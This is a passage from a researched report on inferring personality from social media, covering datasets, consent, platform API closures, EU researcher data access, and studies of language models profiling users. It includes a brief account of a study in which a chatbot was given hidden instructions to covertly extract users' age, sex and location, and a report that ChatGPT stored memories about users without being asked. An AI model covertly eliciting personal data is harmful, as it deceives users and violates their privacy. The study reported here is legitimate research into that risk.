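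Rytting and colleagues do not let people download RU-ADEPT freely. Researchers must describe their plans and submit them for ethical review. The team also withheld more than 420,000 Twitter posts by 96 participants, because Twitter's rules conflicted with what the team had promised those participants. Twitter allowed researchers to share the ID numbers of posts but not the text. An ID number leads to the author's account, so sharing it would have revealed whose personality scores were in the dataset. Sharing only the text would have satisfied the ethics board but broken Twitter's rules.

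### The datasets compared

Other researchers had collected MBTI types from Twitter and from PersonalityCafe, a forum for discussing personality. The largest of these collections, TwiSty, covers 18,168 Twitter users writing in six languages.

| Dataset | People | Personality labels | Consent | Main sampling bias | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myPersonality | 115,864 in one study | Big Five questionnaire | Yes, for research | People who enjoy quizzes, and their friends | Closed, except for a sample of 250 |
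| Student essays | About 2,500 | Big Five questionnaire | Wrote for a study | Students | Open |
| TwiSty | 18,168 | MBTI, self-reported | Not asked | People who tweet their type | Open |
| PersonalityCafe | About 8,600 | MBTI, self-reported | Not asked | People who discuss personality types | Open |
| MBTI9k | 9,111 | MBTI, self-reported | Not asked | Introverted Reddit users | On request |
| PANDORA | 10,288, of whom 1,608 have Big Five scores | MBTI and Big Five, self-reported | Not asked | Young, introverted Reddit users | On request |
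| RU-ADEPT | 1,311 | Big Five and three darker traits, by questionnaire | Yes | Russian speakers who join survey panels | On request, after ethical review |

The 60 papers that Fang and colleagues reviewed used 41 datasets, but other researchers could potentially obtain only 18 of them. Half of those have fewer than about 1,100 entries. Only five have more than 5,000, and four of those consist wholly or mainly of people labelled with MBTI types. The fifth, ChaLearn, contains 10,000 short YouTube clips labelled by strangers, who watched pairs of clips and judged which speaker showed more of a trait. Its labels therefore describe the impression people make, which may differ from how they see themselves. More than 80 percent of the clips used for testing come from the same videos as clips used for training, so a program could do well partly by recognising the speakers.

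So researchers who want a large, accessible dataset usually have to accept a test that most psychologists distrust. None of the 18 datasets includes people's answers to individual questions, so nobody can use them to check how reliable the labels are.

The closure of myPersonality made this shortage worse, but researchers were already collecting labels from public posts. A 2015 Twitter paper subtitled "How to get 1,500 personality tests in a week" did so, followed by TwiSty in 2016 and the PersonalityCafe data in 2017, all while myPersonality was still available. Gathering personality types that people had already posted was quicker and cheaper than testing people. Fang and colleagues' figures cannot separate the effect of the closure from the effect of this convenience, because they cover papers from 2006 to 2022 without comparing the periods before and after the closure.

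Recent research still relies on these collections. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that use language models to assess people and describes personality datasets including the student essays, the PersonalityCafe posts and PANDORA. PostToPersonality, a 2025 system, for example, used the PersonalityCafe posts. Gjurković tested his method on PANDORA in his 2025 thesis, where he still called the lack of large datasets with Big Five labels an open problem.

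Novikov and colleagues found that the essays date from 1997 to 2004 and that students probably wrote at least two each. If one of a student's essays is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model may score well by recognising the student's style.

### Is it acceptable to use public posts without asking?

Gjurković and colleagues did not ask PANDORA's users for consent. They relied on an ethics code for psychologists that allows research on existing records without consent if the researchers protect confidentiality and disclosure would not expose people to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. They added that Reddit users agree to make their comments public, that the team would remove anyone's comments on request, and that an ethics board had approved the study.

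The condition about harm is difficult to meet. PANDORA contains everything the researchers could retrieve that a person had written on Reddit since 2015, not just the comment in which they posted a test score. A user who shared her score in a discussion of personality tests may have written elsewhere about her depression or her employer, trusting her pseudonym to protect her. If someone worked out who she was, those comments could harm her reputation. The right to have comments removed helps only people who know that the dataset exists.

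PANDORA's researchers could have asked everyone through Reddit messages, but many would have ignored the request, and the people who replied might have differed from those who did not. This is the best practical argument for using public posts. It is weaker for personality research than for most subjects because the people in PANDORA had already selected themselves by taking a personality test and posting the result. RU-ADEPT's volunteers are also unrepresentative, but they all took the same tests, and the researchers know which ones.

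Researchers do not need a huge number of people to test a model. With 1,311 participants and a true correlation of 0.3, the measured correlation will fall between about 0.25 and 0.35 in 95 percent of cases, which is precise enough for most purposes. A consenting sample of that size would be a better test than thousands of scraped MBTI types. Training a model takes more data, so the case for using public posts is stronger there, provided the labels are good enough.

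Few researchers have discussed these questions in print. Fang and colleagues examined 60 papers and two earlier surveys and found that only seven reflected on ethics. They consider the use of public profiles ethically ambiguous even where it is legal, and recommend data donation, in which people request their own data from a platform and choose to give it to researchers.

Researchers can sometimes have both scale and consent. Despite its security faults, myPersonality had millions of donors, all of whom had agreed to take part. But it depended on a platform that let a student's quiz spread freely and copy the profiles of everyone who agreed. Gjurković notes that Meta now prohibits researchers from extracting people's personal Facebook statuses.

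## How did platforms change researchers' access to data?

On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks after Wylie's disclosures, Facebook sharply restricted what apps could read. Other platforms later restricted their own APIs or began charging for them. The changes affected personality researchers as well as the many scholars of elections, hate speech and online communities who had been using the same APIs.

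### What Facebook and Instagram closed

Facebook had a separate API for each part of its site. Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, announced changes to several of them at once:

| Channel | What apps could read before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Posts and comments on any page | Apps needed Facebook's approval |
| Groups | Group content, with permission from an administrator or, in some groups, a member | Apps lost the member list, and saw who had written a post only if that person allowed it |
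| Events | Guest lists and posts on the event's wall | Apps lost both |
| Facebook Login (signing in to an app with a Facebook account) | Much of the user's own profile, with permission | Likes, photos and posts needed stricter approval, and many profile fields closed completely |
| Instagram | Data from Instagram's older public API | Facebook shut it that day, almost four months early |

The closed profile fields included religion, political views, relationship status, education and work history. Kosinski and colleagues had taken political views from volunteers' profiles for their 2013 study. Archibong (2018) told developers in *API and Other Platform Product Changes* that an app requesting such a field would now get an empty response, as if the person had never filled it in. Even willing volunteers could no longer share their political views with researchers through an app.

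Likes remained available in principle. But Archibong (2019), in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, wrote that Facebook might not allow apps of "minimal utility" to users, and gave personality quizzes as the example. Facebook could therefore reject an app like myPersonality even if every participant consented.

The restrictions also hindered other kinds of research. During the 2016 US election, researchers could collect every comment on a candidate's Facebook page with its time and the commenter's screen name, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Without names, researchers cannot tell whether a thousand abusive comments came from a thousand people or from ten. They also could no longer use member lists to study how groups overlapped. They had already lost most data on friendship networks when Facebook closed the friend permission.

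### App review and the audit

Facebook uses app review to decide whether an app can access the data its developer requests. Under the 2019 rules, developers had to show that the data would meaningfully improve the user's experience and that they weren't asking for too much in return. A calendar app can easily pass that test, but a research app usually can't because most of the benefit goes to people other than the user.

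Netvizz, a free tool from the University of Amsterdam that many researchers used to collect data from Facebook, failed Facebook's review. Bruns reports in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* that Facebook never made its reasons clear. The tool's developer, Bernhard Rieder, expected that such vague refusals would discourage other academics from maintaining similar software.

Facebook also audited existing apps, starting with those that could read large amounts of data before it tightened its rules in 2014. It first chose apps by how many users they had and how much data they could access, and later also by signs that they might break its policies. If an app raised concerns, investigators looked into the developer's background and analysed the app's activity on Facebook. They could then question the developer, inspect the company or ban the app.

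By September 2019 the audit had covered millions of apps. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Facebook said it had suspended "tens of thousands", while court documents unsealed in Massachusetts the same day put the number at 69,000. These apps came from about 400 developers. The total is a poor measure of how common misuse was, because many of the apps were unreleased tests. According to AppleMagazine's *Facebook Suspends Thousands Of Apps But User Impact Unclear* (2019), the vast majority of suspensions did not follow a serious investigation.

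Outsiders had difficulty checking the results. The Massachusetts attorney general demanded records of the audit, and Facebook argued that they were legally protected. According to Justia's summary of *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*, the state's highest court held that the protection for material prepared for litigation covered the documents in five of the six requests, and sent the case back to a lower court to settle how far that protection went.

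Such an audit was also limited because Facebook could see what data an app had requested but not what the developer did with it afterwards, which was the problem with Kogan's app.

### Was privacy an excuse?

Three weeks after the April changes, Bruns and dozens of other academics published an open letter, *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* (Bruns, 2018). They argued that the restrictions would mainly stop honest researchers, who answer to ethics boards, while unscrupulous companies would find ways around them. They also argued that Facebook would keep all the data for its own advertising business and face less independent criticism. They wanted a separate API for research, open to any scholar whose project had ethical approval, and secure archives where researchers could share data to check one another's results.

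Bruns later called the closures the "APIcalypse". Deen Freelon, who had written software for collecting Facebook data, called the period that followed the "post-API age". *The Post-API Age of Social Media Data Access* (Freelon, Monzer and colleagues, 2024) describes access to platform data as precarious, because platforms keep changing what they offer and so largely determine what anyone can study.

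The main reply is that the scandal began with academic access. Gary King and Nate Persily, two American professors who worked with Facebook on a replacement, wrote that the scandal was "an academic scandal as well". Bruns objects that Kogan was acting as a developer and most likely did not break Facebook's developer agreement. It is fair to say that Kogan was acting as a developer, since any developer could have used the friend permission. But Bruns is wrong about the agreement, because Facebook's policy prohibited selling the data and Kogan admitted that he had gone against its wording.

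The open letter also claimed that universities could be trusted to manage research ethics with great care. But Kogan worked at a university, and the myPersonality password leaked through a university course. Ethical approval for a project does not guarantee that everyone involved will keep the data safe.

A later dispute gives better evidence for Bruns's suspicion. Researchers at New York University (NYU) had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and the site's explanation for showing them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, defended the decision for Facebook, saying that the extension also collected data about people who had not installed it, and tied the decision to the privacy programme that the FTC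 had ordered.

Within days, the FTC's Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to correct this. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, said the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, and that the company had since acknowledged this. He hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

Clark's complaint about people who had not consented resembles the one against GSR, but the NYU team said these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself publishes alongside political ads. The complaint would be serious if the extension had copied data about volunteers' friends. In Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, a researcher who had discussed the subject with Facebook's staff for years concludes that the company considered its reputation and finances as well as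 privacy. That seems right. Facebook had good reasons to protect data after 2018, but it also used privacy to justify stopping research that exposed how its advertising worked.

### Social Science One and differential privacy

King and Persily proposed a replacement, Social Science One, which Facebook announced in April 2018. They thought that fully independent scholars got too little data to be useful, while scholars working inside a company needed its permission to publish. Under their plan, Facebook would supply the data but have no veto over the results, and charitable foundations would pay for the research.

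Proposals had to pass academic peer review and then a review of ethics and privacy. King and Persily made the final choice, relying partly on confidential information from Facebook. Bruns objected that rejected applicants could neither see that information nor appeal. The call for proposals also covered only social media's effects on democracy and elections, and excluded research into Facebook's internal policies or decisions. Researchers could study who shared false news, for instance, but not whether a decision by Facebook's managers had helped it spread.

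Facebook did not release the main dataset until February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook and gave the number of people in each country, age group and gender who had seen, clicked or shared each one. Facebook used differential privacy, adding random errors to the numbers so that they would reveal very little about any individual.

Suppose that 12 women over 65 in a small country clicked on a link about an illness. A neighbour knows that 11 of them did and wants to find out about Maria. An exact count of 12 would tell him. Instead, the publisher adds a random number, or noise, to the count. Small numbers are likelier than large ones, and the chance of drawing a number *x* is proportional to:

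e^(−|*x*|/10)

The published count is then off by an average of 10, either too high or too low. Suppose it is 20. If Maria clicked, the noise was 8, and if she didn't, it was 9. Noise of 8 is only e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely as noise of 9. If the neighbour had thought there was a 50 percent chance that Maria clicked, he should now raise that to about 52.5 percent.

More generally, a method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data never makes any possible result more than e^ε times as likely. In the example, ε is 0.1, and a smaller ε would mean stronger protection.

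An error of 10 makes a count of 12 almost useless but hardly matters for a link with 50,000 clicks. The protection weakens when one person appears in many counts. If Maria could appear in 50, the factor could reach e^5, or about 148, so a large dataset needs much more noise. Facebook drew its noise from a bell curve rather than the distribution in this example, but the principle is the same.

Differential privacy suits questions about large groups, such as whether older people share more false news, but it can't supply a training set for a personality model, which needs each person's Likes matched to their questionnaire score.

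Researchers also had to trust Facebook to prepare the data correctly. In 2021 it emerged that the company had accidentally omitted roughly half of its American users from the data, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed the problem when the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. By then, other researchers had spent well over a year working with the flawed data.

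### The Meta Content Library, X and Reddit

Researchers and journalists could also use CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that showed which public posts were spreading. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library instead. The library adds comments and view counts, but its users must belong to a university or another non-profit research body, which excludes most newsrooms. They also generally have to analyse the data inside a secure system instead of downloading it. The library covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and doesn't show which pages an ordinary user has Liked.

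Twitter gave academics more generous access until Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Its free research programme had let them collect up to 10 million tweets a month. The company, now called X, ended free access in 2023 and initially charged about $42,000 a month for large-scale use. Snurblog, Bruns's research blog, describes a survey of 168 research groups after the closure. About 60 percent of their projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. More than half of the Twitter researchers had cancelled projects because they feared that the company or Musk would sue them. Those who replied may have been the worst affected, so the true proportions could be lower.

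Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API in the same year. For personality research, the new terms of use may matter more than the prices. University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research* explains that researchers can no longer use X data to study an individual's politics or health, and that Reddit prohibits machine learning on its users' data. Collecting another dataset like PANDORA to train a model would therefore break Reddit's rules.

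### Europe's right of access

All of these arrangements depend on the platform's goodwill. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, platforms should provide data that anyone can see on the site without undue delay, but researchers must pass a vetting process to get data that only the platform holds.

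The vetting process could not begin until the EU had written detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an official website, to the regulator in their own country or the one where the platform is based. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
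2. The regulator in the platform's home country has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request for the data. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The platform must provide the data or ask for the request to be changed. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
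4. If the platform disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, for up to 40 working days. If that fails, the regulator's decision stands.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, though it need not be in the EU. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or what platforms do to reduce such risks.

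The rules specifically mention data on profiling and the targeting of advertisements. A researcher could therefore request data to study whether a platform's profiling leads it to show gambling advertisements to people likely to become addicted, which outsiders have never been able to study properly. But someone who only wanted to build a more accurate personality test would have no right to the data.

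The application process is demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for data on how TikTok had promoted paid political content before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the website opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven grounds. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. They concluded that they should have treated the application as a legal case and involved their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start. Regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

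The EU's enforcement on research access has so far concerned public data. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding promises from the shopping site AliExpress, including better access for researchers. In October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. Two steps against Meta in late 2026 concerned other duties, namely handling users' reports and complaints and protecting people from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

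### Data donation

Researchers can avoid asking the platform at all by asking its users. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the big platforms let users download theirs as a file. A typical data donation study works like this:

1. A volunteer fills in a questionnaire, which can include a Big Five test.
2. She asks the platform for her data and waits, sometimes for a few minutes and sometimes for days.
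3. She downloads the file and opens it in the researchers' software, which runs on her own device.
4. The software picks out only what the study needs, such as her Likes, and leaves out things like friends' messages.
5. She looks through the result, deletes anything she would rather keep private and decides whether to send it.
6. The researchers receive the data with a random code that links them to her questionnaire.

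Data donation can pair questionnaire scores with digital footprints, as the old apps did, and can add data those apps never had, such as searches and viewing history. The volunteer sees what she is giving away, and the researchers don't need her friends' data.

Researchers struggle to get enough people to complete a donation. In British surveys, roughly a quarter to a third of Twitter users gave permission to link their accounts to their answers, which took only a moment. Donation takes much more effort. Completion rates vary widely, but many studies get files from fewer than one in five of the people they invite. At a rate of 10 percent, researchers would have to invite about 13,000 people to match RU-ADEPT's 1,311 participants, and more than a million to match the 115,864 in the largest myPersonality study mentioned earlier. myPersonality could grow that large because participants recruited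 their friends and got a score immediately, while donors have to wait for a file.

Those who finish also tend to be more comfortable with technology and less worried about privacy than those who drop out. This is a problem for any study, but especially for one about personality, which measures traits related to patience and caution. In an extreme case, only people of above-average conscientiousness would finish. If a model's estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with conscientiousness in the whole population, the correlation among donors would be only about 0.19, because donors would differ less from one another in conscientiousness. The model would look less accurate than it was, and the researchers would not know how it performed on the other half of the population.

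A simpler method is to ask volunteers for their usernames. In 2018, Mosleh and colleagues recruited 2,010 people for a survey and obtained 1,901 apparently valid Twitter accounts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues later gave 1,384 of those usernames to language models that could browse the web (*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, 2025). The models looked up the accounts and estimated each person's age, gender, social class and politics without using X's API.

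## Can language models profile people without a labelled dataset?

The methods described in earlier sections all required personality labels, collected from a quiz, a paid survey or Reddit posts. A large language model doesn't need this step because it has already been trained on a huge amount of text. Anyone can paste in a person's posts and ask for a personality score. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the user gives the model no labelled examples.

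Closing a dataset such as myPersonality or ordering one company to destroy its models therefore no longer prevents profiling. Researchers still need labels to check whether the scores are right, but someone profiling strangers may not bother to check.

### The first tests, on old posts

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on posts by 1,000 adults from myPersonality who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They split each person's 200 most recent status updates into groups of 20, used instructions a few sentences long to ask the model to rate each group from 1 to 5 on every trait, and averaged the ratings.

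GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.31 with the questionnaire scores, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27. Peters and Matz give an average of 0.37 for the model that Park and colleagues had trained on labelled Facebook posts. By the formula used earlier, a model with a correlation of 0.37 places 62 percent of people on the correct side of the average, and one with a correlation of 0.31 places 60 percent, so the labelled dataset added only about two percentage points. Much of GPT-4's accuracy came from the first 20 updates.

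The estimates exaggerated some differences between men and women and missed others. On the questionnaire, women scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, but in GPT-4's estimates the gap was about 0.9 (both figures are calculated from the paper's test statistics). Women also scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the questionnaire for neuroticism, but GPT-4's estimates did not show this difference. GPT-4 made larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older people on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4's errors did not differ by age.

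These distortions would matter to an employer comparing a man with a woman. But GPT-4 ranked men against other men about as well as it ranked women against other women. When Peters and Matz removed the average gender difference from the estimates, the correlations did not change significantly, and the same was true for age. This partly answers the earlier doubt that a model might only be recognising someone's age and gender rather than measuring personality.

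Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, used language models to infer personal facts instead of personality traits. In one example, someone complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and labelled eight attributes wherever they could, which took about 112 hours. Then they tested nine models. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5 percent of its first guesses correct:

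| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster. At that speed, work that takes people 112 hours would take the models about 28 minutes.

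The test favoured the models, however. The comments came from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and the researchers counted only labels they were at least "quite certain" about. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 people). GPT-4's 85.5 percent accuracy therefore applies only to the quarter of cases where human readers were already fairly sure of the answer. The Reddit users never confirmed the labels, so if GPT-4 and the researchers made the same mistake, GPT-4's answer would count as correct.

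### Personality from short texts

Later studies of personality have used much less text, with mixed results. The most favourable results come from studies of people talking about their own lives. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models transcripts of daily video diaries or of people saying whatever came to mind. The models' Big Five scores agreed with the speakers' questionnaires at least as well as established benchmarks, which included purpose-built models and ratings by other people. The average of the seven models' scores agreed most closely.

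*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release, says that AI can judge personality as accurately as a person's family and friends, or more accurately. It then acknowledges that the study, which had more than 160 participants, did not test this. The claim presumably relies on figures from other studies of other people, as the comparison with spouses did in the 2015 study of Likes. The researchers also did not test whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race.

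Several of the same researchers used language models to look for signs of mental health problems in short diaries (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*). They asked 108 people to record a diary entry of about a minute each day. The typical participant made 15 recordings, or roughly 1,800 words. Six models, including GPT-5, rated problems such as negative emotion and disinhibition. The models' average ratings correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.42 across different people, and at 0.28 across the same person's good and bad days.

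Interviews gave much weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports a highest correlation of only 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini's estimates of conscientiousness. A version of Meta's Llama had correlations of -0.10 on extraversion and neuroticism, so its estimates ran slightly in the wrong direction. The weak results may be partly due to the labels, which came from a questionnaire with only two questions per trait.

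*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, on the student essays, myPersonality and PANDORA. The models only had to classify each writer as high or low on a trait, and none did so reliably. Adding psychological cues to the instructions reduced the number of unusable answers but made the models answer "high" too often. These findings are compatible with Peters and Matz's more impressive-sounding result, because a model that puts 60 percent of people on the correct side of the average is still unreliable.

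Labelled data still helps when it is available. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares ways of scoring answers to open-ended personality assessments. The more the researchers customised a model for the task, the more closely its scores matched those from questionnaires, and zero-shot models matched them least.

### A very accurate model of Myers-Briggs types

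Researchers have reported much higher accuracy for some models trained on labels. In *From Post To Personality*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) used posts by 8,675 members of the PersonalityCafe forum, labelled with the members' self-reported MBTI types. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small DeepSeek model on these examples. To classify a new person, their system finds the five most similar people in the training data, then gives a larger DeepSeek model those people's posts and types along with the new person's posts.

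The system was right 93 percent of the time on introversion or extraversion, 95 percent on intuition or sensing, 93 percent on thinking or feeling, and 89 percent on judging or perceiving. By comparison, the 2007 program that analysed student essays was right 55 percent of the time on extraversion.

The forum probably accounts for much of this difference. Its members are unevenly spread across the types, which can inflate accuracy, as it can in the Reddit datasets. One of the older models that Ma and colleagues tested was right 86 percent of the time about whether people preferred intuition or sensing, although it ranked them hardly better than chance. People on a forum about personality types also tend to mention their own. The cleaning steps that Ma and colleagues list include removing links and special characters, but not the names of types. The system may therefore have found some of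 the answers in the posts.

### Politics and profiles on the web

Language models infer political views more accurately than personality. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run. Their sample included 3,511 Debate.org members who had named their party and 1,992 Reddit users, whom the researchers labelled Republican or Democratic according to which party's forum had consistently upvoted their comments. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, where a perfect model would score 1 and guessing would score about 0.5 in this test.

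On Reddit, GPT-4o scored only 0.61 when given a user's comments from a single non-political forum. The researchers also had the model rate its confidence in each guess, and when they used only the most confident guesses about each person, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 it reached from political comments. On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics did, while sport, music and fashion revealed less. Llama was generally less accurate, but someone who runs it on their own computer does not need a company's permission to profile people.

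The Reddit figures probably overstate how well this would work on the general public, because the users were committed enough to win approval in a partisan forum. A campaign would be more interested in undecided voters, whose comments give fewer clues.

These researchers had to obtain the text before analysing it, but the browsing models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested needed only a username. To find out which parts of a profile the models relied on, the team created 48 fake X accounts and filled them with posts written by GPT-4o. X suspended 21 of the accounts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and a browsing version of Llama never refused to look up the other 27.

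When accounts had little content, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics, which biased their guesses. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers tested GPT-4o and o3 on the real accounts of 1,384 survey participants, who had reported their own age, gender, social class and politics. People who post very little may therefore be harder to profile correctly and more exposed to stereotyped guesses. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as moderate to high. The study did not cover personality.

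Newer models will probably infer such facts more accurately because they are better at using small clues like the hook turn. Personality estimates may improve less, because errors in the questionnaires limit how accurate those estimates can be.

### What ChatGPT remembered

People also tell chatbots things they would never post. ChatGPT can store notes about a user, called memories, and use them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference, 2026) examined the memories stored about 80 people, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men.

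The exported files record each time ChatGPT stored a memory, so the researchers could trace each memory to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. Users had asked for only 84 of these, and ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent without a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but they would have had to miss hundreds for that percentage to change much.

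They then used GPT-4o to sort the memories with categories from research on how people understand one another's minds. It found psychological information in 52 percent of them. Some memories fell into more than one category:

| Category | Share of psychological memories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16% | Wants to work on self-regulation |
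| Emotions | 14% | Sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs | 11% | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
| Knowledge | 7% | Did not know what a Gantt chart was |
| Perceptions | 7% | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down |
| Non-literal meaning | 2% | Compares their hair to a basket of bananas |

The 52 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because any preference or goal counts as psychological. None of the categories is a personality trait, and the researchers did not look for Big Five scores. But some memories are more intimate than a trait score would be. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly when making major career decisions.

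OpenAI stated on its help pages that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. GPT-4o classed 7 percent of the memories, or about 140, as special category data, the kinds of information that EU law protects most strictly. Users had asked ChatGPT to store fewer memories than this in total, so if the labels are right, it must have stored some of the sensitive ones unasked. The labels for personal data are less reliable than those for psychological content. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74 percent of the time for personal data and 93 percent for psychological content.

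GPT-4o judged that 77 percent of the memories repeated or paraphrased the user's words, 14 percent followed logically from them, and 9 percent had little or no support. The paper's more prominent figure of 84 percent is a looser measure, based on how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not check. Others were guesses. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored the memory "User likes Nirvana", which records the same information as a Facebook Like, although the user had not said they liked the band.

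OpenAI has since changed the system. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the new version, introduced in June 2026, continually combines information from past conversations into a profile of the user's preferences, goals and circumstances. Users can read a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may not include everything the system uses. The study's figures therefore describe the older system, and the new one may be harder for outsiders to study.

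### Advertising in chatbots

Until recently, ChatGPT had no advertisements. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that OpenAI was not then interested in adding any, but advised readers to be sceptical, since Facebook had also started without them. Microsoft was already planning advertisements for its Copilot chatbot that would draw on the whole conversation rather than just the latest message.

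OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. As Yildirim reports, the company says it can use past conversations and memories to choose advertisements for users who have enabled personalised advertising. It also says that advertisers cannot see conversations or memories and that advertisements do not influence the chatbot's answers.

If OpenAI keeps its promise about advertisers, they can't take a copy of people's data as GSR did. But they can still target people, as the researchers did in the cosmetics campaign without seeing any individual woman's Likes. A company with chat records may not need personality scores. If ChatGPT has stored that someone wants to sleep better, that detail is more useful to a mattress company than an estimate of their neuroticism. But in the experiments described earlier, personal data added little to a chatbot's ability to win an argument.

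### How a chat log compares with a list of Likes

A profiler who uses Likes needs many of them, and a model to interpret them, to learn much about anyone. Suppose that Fay, who Liked only a meditation page in the earlier example, instead asks a chatbot how to meditate because she has hardly slept since her divorce. Anyone who reads her message can tell, without a model, that she is divorced and sleeping badly.

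Someone who Likes a page usually expects friends to see it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot feels private. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yildirim that people confide in chatbots much as they confide in a stranger on a plane. The difference, she said, is that "the AI definitely is recording the conversation."

A chatbot can also profile people by asking them questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), GPT-4 interviewed people and estimated their personality from the conversation. Li and colleagues give the highest correlation with a standard questionnaire as 0.443, compared with 0.33 for the best trait in the study of Facebook posts. Staab and colleagues showed how someone could misuse this ability by giving a friendly chatbot hidden instructions to find out its users'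 age and sex and where they lived. It guessed correctly 59 percent of the time over 224 conversations. But GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the experiment is weak evidence of what real people would reveal.

Chat logs are also harder to interpret than Likes because people use chatbots to write fiction, do their jobs and ask questions on behalf of others. One memory in Dash and colleagues' data recorded that the user had reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House, apparently in a model of a political system. A question about diabetes might come from a patient, a patient's daughter or a nursing student. People can Like a page to please a friend, but they rarely Like hundreds of pages for someone else.

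Likes are also easier to compare, because every Like of a page is recorded in the same way. This helped Kosinski and colleagues test their method on tens of thousands of people. There is much less evidence on everyday chat logs. Dash and colleagues had 80 donors and did not compare the memories with a personality questionnaire, so their study cannot show whether a year of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT would reveal someone's personality better than a few hundred Likes.

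## What does the law now say about inferred personality?

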